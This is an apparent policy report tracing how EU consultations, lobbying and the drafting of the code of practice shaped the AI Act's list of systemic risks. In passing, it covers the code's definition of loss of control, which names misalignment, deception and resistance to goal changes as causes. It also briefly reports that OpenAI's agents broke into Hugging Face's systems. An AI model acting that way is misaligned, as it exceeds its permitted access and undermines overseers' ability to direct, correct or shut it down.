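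The Commission received 1,216 responses. They came from 505 organizations based in the EU, 119 organizations elsewhere, 132 private citizens, and 460 respondents whose entries did not identify them. About 40 percent of the EU organizations were companies or business associations. Science|Business' *Opinion almost equally divided* reported that 42 percent of respondents wanted a new legal framework, 33 percent thought changes to existing law could be enough, and 3 percent were satisfied with the law as it stood.

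Political scientists later analysed the answers of the 505 EU-based organizations. The questionnaire had asked respondents to rate six worries about AI from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). The worries were that AI might endanger safety, breach fundamental rights, discriminate, act in ways nobody can explain, make compensation harder to get, or be inaccurate. The researchers averaged each organization's six ratings into a concern score.

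A second score measured preferred stringency using six possible legal requirements, which covered training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, robustness and accuracy, human oversight, and liability and safety. A regression then gave the expected scores for each type of organization.

| Type of organization | Concern about AI | Preferred stringency |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and business associations | 3.92 | 4.18 |
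| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, such as trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Business respondents scored 0.47 points below academics and 0.68 below NGOs on concern, and 0.36 and 0.54 points below them on stringency. Still, their average score of 4.18 means that they generally considered these requirements important. The gap may be larger than it looks, because an NGO that already rates everything at 5 cannot give a higher rating.

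Technology companies were about 0.4 points less concerned than other businesses, but this difference could be due to chance. The two groups wanted about equally strict rules.

The researchers also compared countries by the strength of their commercial AI sectors, using scores from 0 to 10 from the Global AI Index, which ranks countries on measures such as investment and the number of AI companies. The expected concern of a business fell from about 4.1 in the weakest sector to 3.8 in the strongest, and its preferred stringency fell from about 4.4 to 4.1. The gap between business and everyone else was wider where the sector was stronger. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that companies in those countries stood to gain more from permissive rules, while other groups there had seen more of AI's problems. The 0.3-point shift is smaller than the gap between business and NGOs, so the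 type of organization mattered more than the strength of the country's AI sector.

These ratings do not measure what companies thought about catastrophe, because the six worries did not include weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A company afraid of engineered viruses could express that fear only by giving "endanger safety" a high rating, and a company afraid of faulty brakes would also have rated it highly.

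### What the position papers and the 2021 feedback discussed

Many respondents attached position papers, in which they could raise any topic. For the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), consultants read 408 of these papers and took up to three central points from each, without a preset list of topics. The most common point, in at least 74 papers, was that the definition of "high-risk" was unclear or needed work. At least 52 papers dealt with liability, 52 with a voluntary labelling scheme, and 42 with fundamental rights.

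None of the leading arguments was about the four catastrophic concerns. The closest was from several respondents who asked officials to consider harm to society as a whole, such as harm to democracy and the environment. The consultants counted only three points per paper, so a brief remark about weapons in a paper on liability would not appear in their results.

Companies' objections were mostly about procedure. The US Chamber of Commerce warned that mandatory approval before sale would be "a significant bottleneck", especially for small firms. OpenAI wanted a permanent secretariat and a committee of experts, with money for "continuous measurement, assessment, and 'spot check' activities". Of the requests the consultants quote, OpenAI's is the closest to what the Act later created for powerful models, including an AI Office inside the Commission and a scientific panel. But at least 39 papers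 favored some new EU body, so the resemblance is weak evidence of OpenAI's influence.

The European Commission published its proposal in April 2021 and wrote in the *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) that stakeholders had been "largely supportive of regulatory intervention". The feedback period that followed closed on August 6 with 304 submissions, according to JD Supra. Tech Monitor described this as far more than other technology bills had drawn, and found that technology companies and industry bodies mostly wanted greater clarity.

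The definition of AI was again a main target of criticism. National AI associations from seven countries, including Germany, France and Poland, called it too broad in the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission’s regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). Other commenters thought the law would miss too much. Clarke and Whittlestone (2021) argued in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation* that eight high-risk categories were not enough for a technology that changes so fast. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, told the Commission that the proposal dealt poorly with systems that have many uses, such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

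The last point, on general-purpose AI, mattered most for catastrophic risk, because the Commission's proposal classified AI by its intended purpose. It treated software for screening job applicants as high-risk, but not spam filters. GPT-3, which could write a rejection letter or a poem, had no single purpose, so the proposal had no category for it.

### Sorting the submissions by computer

The Commission summarises consultations by type of respondent, as the political scientists did. In *Mining EU consultations through AI*, Di Porto and colleagues tested whether respondents of the same type gave similar responses. They measured the similarity of 830 responses to the proposals for the AI Act and two laws on online platforms and digital markets. One method compared the words respondents used, and another used a language model to compare the meaning of the responses.

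Small and medium-sized companies had low similarity to one another in all three consultations and under both methods, although the Commission treats them as a single opinion group. A claim such as "small businesses fear the cost of compliance" may therefore describe only some of them. The researchers found that the Commission has no standard method for grouping opinions, and warned that bad grouping can make a minority view look like the majority's.

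Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Traceable by Design* that clustering can't show which passage of which submission supports a position. Their system extracts topics along with exact quotations. In a 2025 consultation on consumer law, about 11 percent of what it extracted fell outside the topics they had set in advance. Running it on the AI Act files would be a fairly easy way to find out how many respondents mentioned weapons or loss of control.

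In a Leiden University master's thesis, *What Survives Legalisation?*, Lake (2026) examined which ideas lasted. Lake kept 326 of 440 position papers from 2020 and wrote rules that assign sentences to themes such as innovation, rights or oversight. Grouping the papers by their mix of themes produced six clusters. Lake then compared each cluster's mix with those of the White Paper and the final Act.

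All six clusters resembled the Act less than they had resembled the White Paper. The resemblance fell least for the clusters concerned with oversight, standards and administrative design, and most for the industry and innovation clusters, with the rights cluster in between. Lake's explanation is that lawmakers can only keep ideas they can turn into enforceable duties. For example, they can turn a request for human oversight of a medical device into an article, but not a request that Europe lead the world in AI.

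The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin, as expected of a 10,000-word student project. Any statute devotes more text to duties and authorities than a policy paper does, so the oversight clusters would probably have come out ahead regardless of how the Commission used the submissions. The rules classified only about 9 percent of sentences. Lake writes that the pattern was already visible in the 2021 proposal, but did not include it in the comparison. The themes also include no category for general-purpose models, the largest subject added to the law after 2020.

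### How general-purpose models entered the law

Member state governments, negotiating in the Council, took up the problem first.

- November 2021: Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, proposed that putting a general-purpose system on the market should not by itself bring it under the law.
- May 2022: France, chairing in its turn, proposed the reverse. General-purpose systems that people might use for high-risk purposes would have to meet some of the high-risk requirements.
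- December 2022: the Council adopted a version of the French idea and left the Commission to work out the details later, after a consultation.
- June 2023: the European Parliament voted for separate duties on "foundation models", including assessing and reducing foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy.
- December 2023: negotiators agreed on duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for models with systemic risk.

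OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and it was very popular by January. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* recounts that legislators were already debating the Commission's proposal at the time. ChatGPT helps explain why Parliament wrote special duties in 2023, but not the French text, which came six months before the release. The Council had wanted an extra consultation on how to apply the rules, but it never took place in that form because the negotiators replaced the Council's scheme with their own.

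Companies lobbied throughout, mostly for lighter rules. In September 2022 OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, as Time magazine reported the following year. After Parliament's vote in June 2023, about 150 business executives signed an open letter warning that Europe would "miss the chance to rejoin the technological avant-garde". In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The developers Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had been pressing their governments for a lighter approach.

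The lobbyists got part of what they wanted. OpenAI argued that a general model is not high-risk merely because someone could misuse it. The final Act roughly matches that position, since it attaches high-risk duties to uses and covers models in a separate chapter. The Act also includes a voluntary code of practice, similar to the three governments' codes of conduct, but the duties themselves stayed binding. On this evidence, industry narrowed the rules for powerful models but did not originate them.

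Private lobbying of EU officials is harder to trace than comments in an American docket. Comments on Have Your Say stay on a public website, but a paper sent to an official usually becomes public only if a journalist or campaigner obtains it. The known cases are therefore an unknown share of the total, probably skewed towards large American companies that reporters were watching.

### The threshold of 10^25 operations

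The negotiators chose the amount of computation used in training as the way to identify models that carry systemic risk. They set the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second would together perform 10^19 per second and reach the threshold in a million seconds, or about 12 days.

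The law presumes that a model above the threshold has the high-impact capabilities that make a risk systemic. Its developer must notify the Commission but may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can adjust the threshold as technology changes.

The amount of computation used to train a model is an imperfect measure of how dangerous it is. A small model trained on virology data might help a bioterrorist more than a much larger one trained on novels. But a developer can estimate computation before training starts, and nobody has to agree on how to test for dangerous skills. Using this measure also made the rules easier to accept politically. The Commission said at the time that the threshold would cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, whereas Mistral's published models were much smaller.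 A government worried about its national champion could therefore agree to binding duties that, for the moment, fell on American firms.

The origin of the EU's exact figure, 10^25 operations, is less clear. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed less than six weeks before the EU deal, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's threshold was ten times lower, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations fell under the EU's duties but not the American reporting rule. The timing suggests that the EU borrowed from the order but does not prove it. Neither the White Paper questionnaire nor the 2021 proposal contained a computing threshold for the public to comment on.

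The threshold fits Lake's argument better than most of the examples in the thesis. The phrase "models that could cause a catastrophe" is hard to enforce, and the threshold turned it into a count of operations that a regulator can check.

### The 2025 guidelines

By 2025 the law was settled, and companies wanted to know whom it covered. The European Commission opened a targeted consultation on April 22 for people with practical experience of the subject (*Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). It closed on May 22 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission closes consultation on guidelines on general-purpose AI models*, 2025). Respondents could comment on a draft, the AI Office's working document (European Commission, *Commission Guidelines to Clarify the Scope of the Obligations of Providers*, 2025).

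The most visible change was to the threshold at which a model counts as general-purpose. The April working document suggested 10^22 training operations for models that generate text or images, and the final guidelines of July 2025 raised this to 10^23. The change spared smaller developers the basic duties on documentation and copyright. It made no difference to catastrophic risk, because the threshold for systemic risk stayed at 10^25.

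Developers above that threshold must now send the European Commission documents including notifications, reports of serious incidents and, if they signed the voluntary code of practice, a safety framework and a report on each model. Developers that did not sign must still comply and must explain how they intend to do so.

### The Digital Omnibus

On September 16, 2025, the European Commission opened a call for evidence on simplifying its digital laws, as Agence Europe's *European Commission launches work on its future ‘omnibus’ legislation* reported. An omnibus is a single law that amends several others. Slides from the Council of the EU list three public consultations, on AI, cybersecurity and data, plus the call for evidence, meetings with companies and a panel of small businesses. The Commission gave much the same list in its omnibus proposal and said the AI consultation sought to identify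 problems in applying the Act.

That question was bound to favor organizations with compliance problems to report. The main dispute was about delay. Industry groups wanted to "stop the clock" on the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply in August 2026, because the technical standards for compliance were not ready. Liberties, a network of civil liberties groups, replied in *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025) that officials should reject such calls "out of hand". It also wanted the Commission to enforce the Act's incident-reporting requirements.

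The Commission's November 2025 proposal tied the new starting date to the arrival of standards, with a final deadline in case they were late. DIGITALEUROPE, the main technology trade association in Brussels, supported the pause in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) and also asked legislators to use the time to check whether the Act worked. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that the Commission had skipped an impact assessment by calling far-reaching changes merely technical.

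The proposal took effect as law on July 27, 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have started, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Legislators dropped the link to standards and set fixed start dates of December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. The same week, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* (2026), the Commission was circulating draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, the question that had troubled respondents most in 2020.

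Legislators also went beyond the proposal by banning AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or depict child sexual abuse. The ban takes effect on December 2, 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. As with general-purpose models, an important addition came after the consultations had ended.

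The omnibus had two opposing effects on the regulation of catastrophic risk. The postponed rules include those for AI that controls road traffic or supplies of water, gas and electricity, so operators of such systems have sixteen more months without the Act's specific duties. However, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the main changes. Under the plan that the Commission showed the Council of the EU, the office would supervise most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as the model itself. One authority could then examine the model and those systems together, which no office does under OMB's rules for American agencies.

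### How much came from the consultations

| Concern | In the 2020 and 2021 consultations | How it entered the Act | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN misuse | Not among the leading arguments | Rules on systemic risk, agreed in 2023 | Binding duty for the most capable models |
| Large-scale cyberattack | Not among the leading arguments | Rules on systemic risk, agreed in 2023 | Binding duty for the most capable models |
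| Loss of control | Human oversight of particular systems, a common subject | Rules on systemic risk, agreed in 2023 | Binding duty for the most capable models |
| Failure of critical systems | Disputes over which uses are high-risk | High-risk rules, in the plan since 2020 | Binding duty, postponed to 2027 and 2028 |

Only the last row shows a clear, though modest, effect of the consultations on the law. Even there, the Commission had named energy and transport as risky sectors before anyone commented. Respondents argued about where to draw the boundary, and the final Act lists specific uses instead of applying the two-step test that many of them had criticized.

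On the other three concerns, the consultations contributed little beyond general support for regulation and for some kind of EU authority. The Future of Life Institute's 2021 feedback is the most likely to have directly influenced the Act. It identified the gap that the Council began to fill that November, and the institute later lobbied legislators on the same point. But it was one of 304 submissions, and officials who had read about GPT-3 could have noticed the gap on their own.

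Legislators wrote the Act's preamble after the consultations. It lists weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among its examples of systemic risk, but it does not specify what a developer must test for. The Commission left that to the code of practice. The 2024 consultation on the code drew nearly 430 submissions and was the first in which the public could comment on catastrophic risk as part of EU law.

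## Which risks the EU code of practice counts as systemic

The EU code of practice lists the systemic risks that developers must assess under the AI Act. Its drafters published three versions before the final one, took comments on each, and explained many of their changes in notes beside the text. Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control were on the list in every version. Discrimination was on it for two drafts before the drafters moved it to a weaker tier.

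### How the code works and who wrote it

Developers that sign the code can show they comply with the Act by following it. Andrews reported for IAPP that the Commission promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty. Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance, and the drafters wrote that a gap in the code does not excuse a developer from addressing a systemic risk.

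The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four groups. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should govern it. About 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society took part.

The opening consultation drew 427 submissions in 2024. Surveys of the participants drew 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. ACT (2024), the app developers' association, published its completed form for the first draft. For each measure, the form offered four ratings, ranging from removing it to "close to where it needs to be", and 2,000 characters for an explanation. The AI Office promised to keep the answers confidential, so outsiders mostly see filings that were leaked or that the respondents published themselves. Influence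 is therefore harder to trace than in an American docket, though the drafts are easier to compare.

### The list in four versions

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) appeared in November 2024, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in December 2024, and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) in March 2025. The final text came out in July 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the part on systemic risk.

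| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Cyber offence | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Loss of control | Required | Required, as "loss of human oversight" | Required | Required |
| Manipulation | Required | Required | Required, with a narrower definition | Required, with a somewhat wider definition |
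| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Required | Required | Conditional | Screened |
| Other fundamental rights, such as privacy | Optional | Considered | Conditional | Screened |
| Major accidents and infrastructure failures | Optional | Considered | Conditional | Screened |

The labels in the table mean the following:

- Required: every signatory must assess the risk.
- Optional: a signatory may add the risk to its assessment.
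- Considered: a signatory must think about the risk when it looks for additional ones.
- Conditional: a signatory must assess the risk only if it can reasonably foresee that the model will pose it, and only if the risk is specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.
- Screened: a signatory must draw on the risk when it lists possible systemic risks, and must then assess the ones it judges to be systemic.

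The drafters demoted discrimination from the required list and, for a time, the parts of manipulation that concerned democracy. They did not demote fundamental rights as a whole, because privacy was never on that list. The first draft already had the two tiers of risk in a looser form, though campaigners have dated them to the second draft.

The list of required risks also never included failure of critical systems, one of the four catastrophic concerns. It covers a cyberattack on a power grid, but a blackout that a model causes by mistake falls in the weaker tier, along with privacy risks.

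Some required entries kept their names but changed in content. The first two drafts covered weapons attacks, and the third added accidents, so a laboratory release that a model helped cause could count. The manipulation entry changed more. In the first draft, it included disinformation, election interference and loss of trust in the media. The third draft defined it as distorting people's behavior, especially over a long conversation, in a way that causes large-scale harm, and gave fraud as one example. That draft also put risks to democratic processes in the weaker tier. The final definition covers attempts to influence large populations and includes a note that such capabilities could undermine democratic processes.

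The code at first gave loss of control a single line and listed automated AI research as a separate risk. In December the drafters merged the two under the name "loss of human oversight". They restored "loss of control" in March, crediting commenters who had found that name clearer. The final version defines the risk as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and includes misalignment, deception and resistance to changes in the model's goals among the possible causes. NIST's misuse guidance mentions loss of control only in passing.

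### What a signatory must do about a required risk

For each required risk, a signatory has to:

1. Write scenarios in which the model could cause the harm.
2. Test the model, for example by having experts try to break its safeguards or by measuring how much it helps novices, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm.
3. Compare the result with measurable levels of capability that it set in advance, including at least one the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin.
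4. Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model, or withhold or recall it.

The Center for AI Policy had asked NIST for the same kind of advance limit.

If a model ranks job applicants and marks down those with foreign names, the developer must list discrimination as a possible systemic risk and analyze it. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. If older and weaker models have the same bias, the developer can conclude that the risk is not systemic, and it then doesn't have to write scenarios, run tests or set limits for it. The developer must do all three for nerve agents, even if it is sure that the model is harmless.

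This test resembles a measure of marginal risk against earlier models, so it excludes harm that older models already cause, however large. If the developer decides that discrimination is systemic, it may use criteria other than measurable levels of capability when those don't suit the risk. It doesn't have that option for the four required risks.

The code also sets a baseline for comparing models, which NIST had not done. A signatory can skip outside testing if its model is no more capable than a "safe reference model" and there is no reason to think it more dangerous. The reference can be a model on the market before July 2025, or a newer one that has passed the full assessment. Approved models can become references themselves, so small increases in danger could add up, although the code requires a margin for uncertainty in each comparison.

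### What companies and trade associations wanted

Copyright mattered more to industry than catastrophic risk. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation with the German campaign group LobbyControl, quotes a business association that called copyright the "make or break" chapter. A nonprofit representative told the investigators that companies had also resisted outside evaluation and risk reduction, but far less.

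The Center for Data Innovation's *Submission to the Multi-stakeholder Consultation* made two requests about the list of systemic risks, and they favored different risks. It asked the AI Office to separate "actual risk from speculative risk" and base developers' duties mainly on harms already observed. It also asked for the list to match the work of AI safety institutes and other international bodies. In 2024 the first request favored discrimination, which had a long record of observed harm, over loss of control, which had very little. The second favored weapons and cyberattacks, which were central to the US AI Safety Institute's guidance.

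The drafters rejected the first request, and their preamble applies the precautionary principle to risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. The final list is much closer to the second request.

In the American dockets, the objection to "speculative" risks came mostly from businesses and their allies, but in Brussels a civil liberties group also raised it. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) complained that the first draft neglected proven harms to rights in favor of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood". A few months later it urged the White House to adopt standards for both catastrophic and present risks, so it was probably objecting to the order of priority rather than to safety testing itself.

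In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft, Hugging Face warned that risks "more grounded in recent evidence" would get too few resources. The evidence has changed since then, partly because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's own systems in July 2026. Someone making the same argument today would find it harder to call loss of control theoretical.

In papers sent to EU governments, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be moved to the optional risks. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained the papers. Meta called the second draft of the code "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper.

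*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, proposed more generally that the list cover only risks that developers can effectively reduce in the model itself. This would exclude much discrimination, since a hiring tool's effects depend on how an employer uses it. ACM Europe TPC (2024), the European policy committee of a computing society, had made a related point about the first draft, saying that many measures, starting with the list of risks, seemed to depend on how others would deploy the model. The argument had some support beyond the companies that stood to benefit.

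ACT was more concerned with costs. It wanted ready-made templates and lighter documentation for small companies.

### Objections from rights groups and the Act's negotiators

After the third draft appeared, the main objections came from civil society groups. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk names fundamental rights, and that its preamble gives discrimination and loss of privacy as examples. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter, also objected to how the draft treated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

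The European consumer organization BEUC was milder in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025). It thanked the chairs for their openness but found "significant shortcomings", and concentrated on transparency and the list of risks.

Fortune (2025) reported in late March that lawmakers who had shaped the Act feared the Commission would weaken it under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration. Eight of the Act's negotiators wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible. They included Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the law, and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the Council.

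The negotiators argued that the drafters had confused two questions: which models count as posing systemic risk, and which risks the developers of those models must assess. A model's capabilities matter to the first question. But on the negotiators' reading, developers must assess all the serious risks the Act names, including those to fundamental rights and democracy, whether or not advanced capabilities cause them.

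They also said that assessing these risks had become entirely voluntary. That was an overstatement, because the third draft still required developers to assess other risks that met its conditions. In practice, though, the developer would decide whether a risk met them, as a representative of the rights group Article 19 told Corporate Europe Observatory.

5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (April 2025) added that leaving these risks off the required list might mislead developers about their legal duties.

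The final text partly addresses these critics' concerns. The drafters replaced the third draft's conditions with compulsory screening, named non-discrimination and privacy among the examples to draw on, and listed capabilities that could seriously infringe fundamental rights as a new possible source of risk. But they did not return discrimination to the required list.

| Request | Outcome in the final code |
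|---|---|
| Limit duties mainly to observed risks (Center for Data Innovation) | Refused |
| Take discrimination off the required list (Google, Microsoft) | Granted |
| Cover only risks that developers can reduce in the model (unsigned paper) | Granted in part, since other risks remain subject to screening |
| Lighter duties for small companies (ACT) | Granted in part, with shorter reports and help from the AI Office |
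| Treat fundamental rights as a core systemic risk (CDT, the Act's negotiators) | Refused, but with stronger screening |

### Did the Act require the change?

The chairs said they cut the list in March to focus it on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and because other laws dealt better with the risks they removed. They named the Act's rules on AI systems, the EU's data protection law and its laws on online platforms.

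The first reason has a solid basis in the Act, which defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and only afterwards lists the kinds of harm, including harm to fundamental rights. The negotiators' reading gives little weight to that opening condition, but the chairs' reading leaves little room for the preamble's examples of discrimination and privacy. The chairs' reading also doesn't fit manipulation well, since weaker models can deceive people too. The chairs still held this view in July, when they asked the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

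However, the Act's wording cannot explain why the chairs took discrimination off the list in March, because they had kept it on in November and December under the same definition. Something else must have changed their reading, whether comments, pressure or second thoughts.

The second reason is weaker. A law on hiring software binds the companies that make and use it, but the bias may come from how the developer trained the underlying model. The civil society groups made this point in their April letter. An employer can stop using a biased tool, but it usually can't retrain the model.

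### How much industry pressure explains

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argue that the largest technology companies used their better access to weaken the code. Model developers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs, and American companies made up nearly half of those invited. The roughly 350 other organizations mostly took part in large online meetings, where they typed questions in advance and voted on them. They got their own workshop only after the third draft. According to Article 19's representative, the organizers told them then that only minor changes were possible.

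*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported the Commission's reply that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had used the same channels. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the third draft, which lists workshops for providers but none for anyone else in its account of the process. Google, however, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers.

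The investigators also found that the consultants supporting the AI Office had business ties to Microsoft, Google or Amazon. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the groups took this to the EU's ombudsman. But the investigators said that the consultants organized meetings and summarized comments while the chairs wrote the text, so the business ties are weak evidence about the list of systemic risks.

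The evidence about discrimination is much better. Two companies used the same words to request a specific edit, and the next draft included it. This seems unlikely to be chance, though the chairs might have heard the same request from others in the confidential surveys.

Pressure alone does not explain why the other required risks stayed in the code. Companies that could get discrimination removed might also have tried to remove loss of control, but nothing in the leaked papers the investigators describe suggests that they did. One likely reason is that the remaining risks meant less new work and less legal exposure. The chairs noted in March that publishing safety frameworks was already common practice in the industry, and Anthropic was already testing its models for help with weapons. Testing for mass discrimination would have added work and might have produced evidence for lawsuits.

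### Measurement and the drafters' backgrounds

A stricter test of measurability does not explain why the drafters removed discrimination. In the second draft they published the criteria they had used to choose risks, including whether developers could assess a risk and whether someone had already shown how. Discrimination met those criteria. In March the drafters removed both discrimination and the criteria, but they kept loss of control, which is probably harder to measure.

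*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) also counts against this explanation. The 76 experts it surveyed, including specialists in discrimination and bias, considered many ways of reducing systemic risks both effective and technically feasible.

Measurement may have mattered in a narrower way. The code asks companies to set levels of capability and stop when a model reaches one without adequate safeguards. This suits weapons risks, because a more capable model is usually more dangerous. Bias doesn't rise with capability in the same way, and may even fall. In December the drafters had described discrimination as a risk from models' "propensities", or tendencies, which fit poorly into a scheme built around capabilities.

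Several of the drafters were known for work on catastrophic risk. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical safeguards, leads the *International AI Safety Report*. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the governance group, works at GovAI, whose researchers had urged NIST to strengthen its misuse guidance. The December draft used recognition in international reports as one criterion for choosing risks, and its first example of a scientific report was the interim version of Bengio's report.

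These backgrounds help explain why loss of control was on the list from the beginning, although the Commission's 2020 questionnaire had not asked about it. They cannot explain the change in March, since the same people had written the two drafts that included discrimination. They may have influenced which risks the chairs defended hardest under pressure, but the published notes do not show that.

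The evidence best supports a combination of these explanations. Companies asked the chairs to drop discrimination, the chairs could justify agreeing by citing the Act's definition, and discrimination was the easiest required risk to remove because the scheme was built around capabilities.

### Signatures, and the code in 2026

The Commission and the AI Board, where member states sit, approved the code in August 2025, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. The signatories include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the safety and security chapter, which suggests that the risk list was not its reason for declining the others.

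Meta refused to sign the code, a decision it had announced in February, months before the text was final (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*). Nemitz and Oueslati argue that EU officials had come to treat signatures from American companies as the measure of success, which gave the companies a reason to threaten not to sign. Nemitz is a former Commission official and the article is an opinion piece, but the timing of Meta's announcement supports their argument. They think the Commission should have been bolder, because it can make the code the official method of compliance without the companies' signatures.

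Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) was more positive about the code, judging that it could help shape international rules for the most capable models, despite complaints about privileged access and the speed of drafting.

The Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine their developers was due to begin a year later. Outsiders can see little of how signatories apply the list, because the full safety frameworks and model reports go only to the AI Office. In the third draft, the chairs had already limited publication to cases where it is needed to assess or reduce risk. A company that screened out discrimination as a systemic risk would have explained this to officials but not necessarily to the public.

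The Hugging Face break-in falls within the subjects that OpenAI agreed to assess. The code's third draft set a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity incident involving a model. Any report OpenAI made under the code would have gone to officials.

The EU's Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that amended the AI Act, has undermined one of the chairs' reasons for the shorter list. They had expected the Act's high-risk rules to cover discrimination and infrastructure failures, but legislators have postponed those rules until December 2027 or later. For now, a developer can decide that biased hiring is not a systemic risk, and the Act's specific duties on hiring software do not yet apply, though data protection and equality laws do.

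In November 2024 the drafters asked how the list should treat child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. In the end they named both only as examples for screening. Critics of the third draft got more on this issue from legislators, who put a ban in the omnibus, than from the chairs.

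## What predicts whether a concern reaches the final text

It is hard to say what, if anything, campaigners' letters about the EU code contributed to the later ban on AI-made sexual images. Political scientists have studied for decades whether public comments influence final rules, mostly in American rulemaking unrelated to AI.

### Research on rulemaking in general

Early studies by Marissa Golden in 1998 and David Nixon and colleagues in 2002 found little evidence that comment periods gave business disproportionate influence, according to a review by Tran and colleagues. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, came to the opposite conclusion. They analyzed more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them, and found that business commenters influenced the final rules while other commenters did not. The influence of business grew with its share of the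 comments.

The number of comments alone helps ordinary citizens much less. In 2022 Steven Balla and colleagues studied mass comment campaigns, in which an organization gets many people to send the same letter, and found that they had little measurable influence on final rules. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research that found little new information in such letters. Rachel Topazian and colleagues surveyed 115 former EPA regulators, who said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. These findings may partly explain why thousands of letters about copyright had no visible effect on the White House's AI Action Plan.

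Detailed letters also often fail to change the final rule. A 2026 study by Alexander Love, summarized by Tran and colleagues, examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations of public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that officials acknowledge comments to build a record that will stand up in court, while keeping their freedom to decide. A citation in a final rule is therefore weak evidence that a trade association's letter influenced it.

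*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) compares individual obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties, in 36 EPA rules. Fan and Yao selected the rules from 6,145 dockets opened between 2010 and 2022, some at random and some because they were extreme cases, and collected 70,075 comments on them. Rules that drew more engagement changed more. But within a rule, neither the amount of comment on an obligation nor the type of commenter was clearly associated with how that obligation changed, and most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had addressed.

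The two results may be compatible. A rule that threatens a powerful industry will probably attract many business letters and close attention from the agency's lawyers, the White House and Congress. If researchers compare whole rules, they can credit the letters with changes that had other causes. Comparing obligations within one rule removes much of that problem. However, Fan and Yao studied only 36 rules from one agency.

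The kind of request also matters. *When Will They Listen?*, a paper from George Mason University's Mercatus Center, reports that agencies writing rules with large economic effects made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests to change the policy succeeded significantly less often. NIST's misuse guidance fits this pattern, since the AI Alliance got a heading clarified but requests to extend the guidance to discrimination failed.

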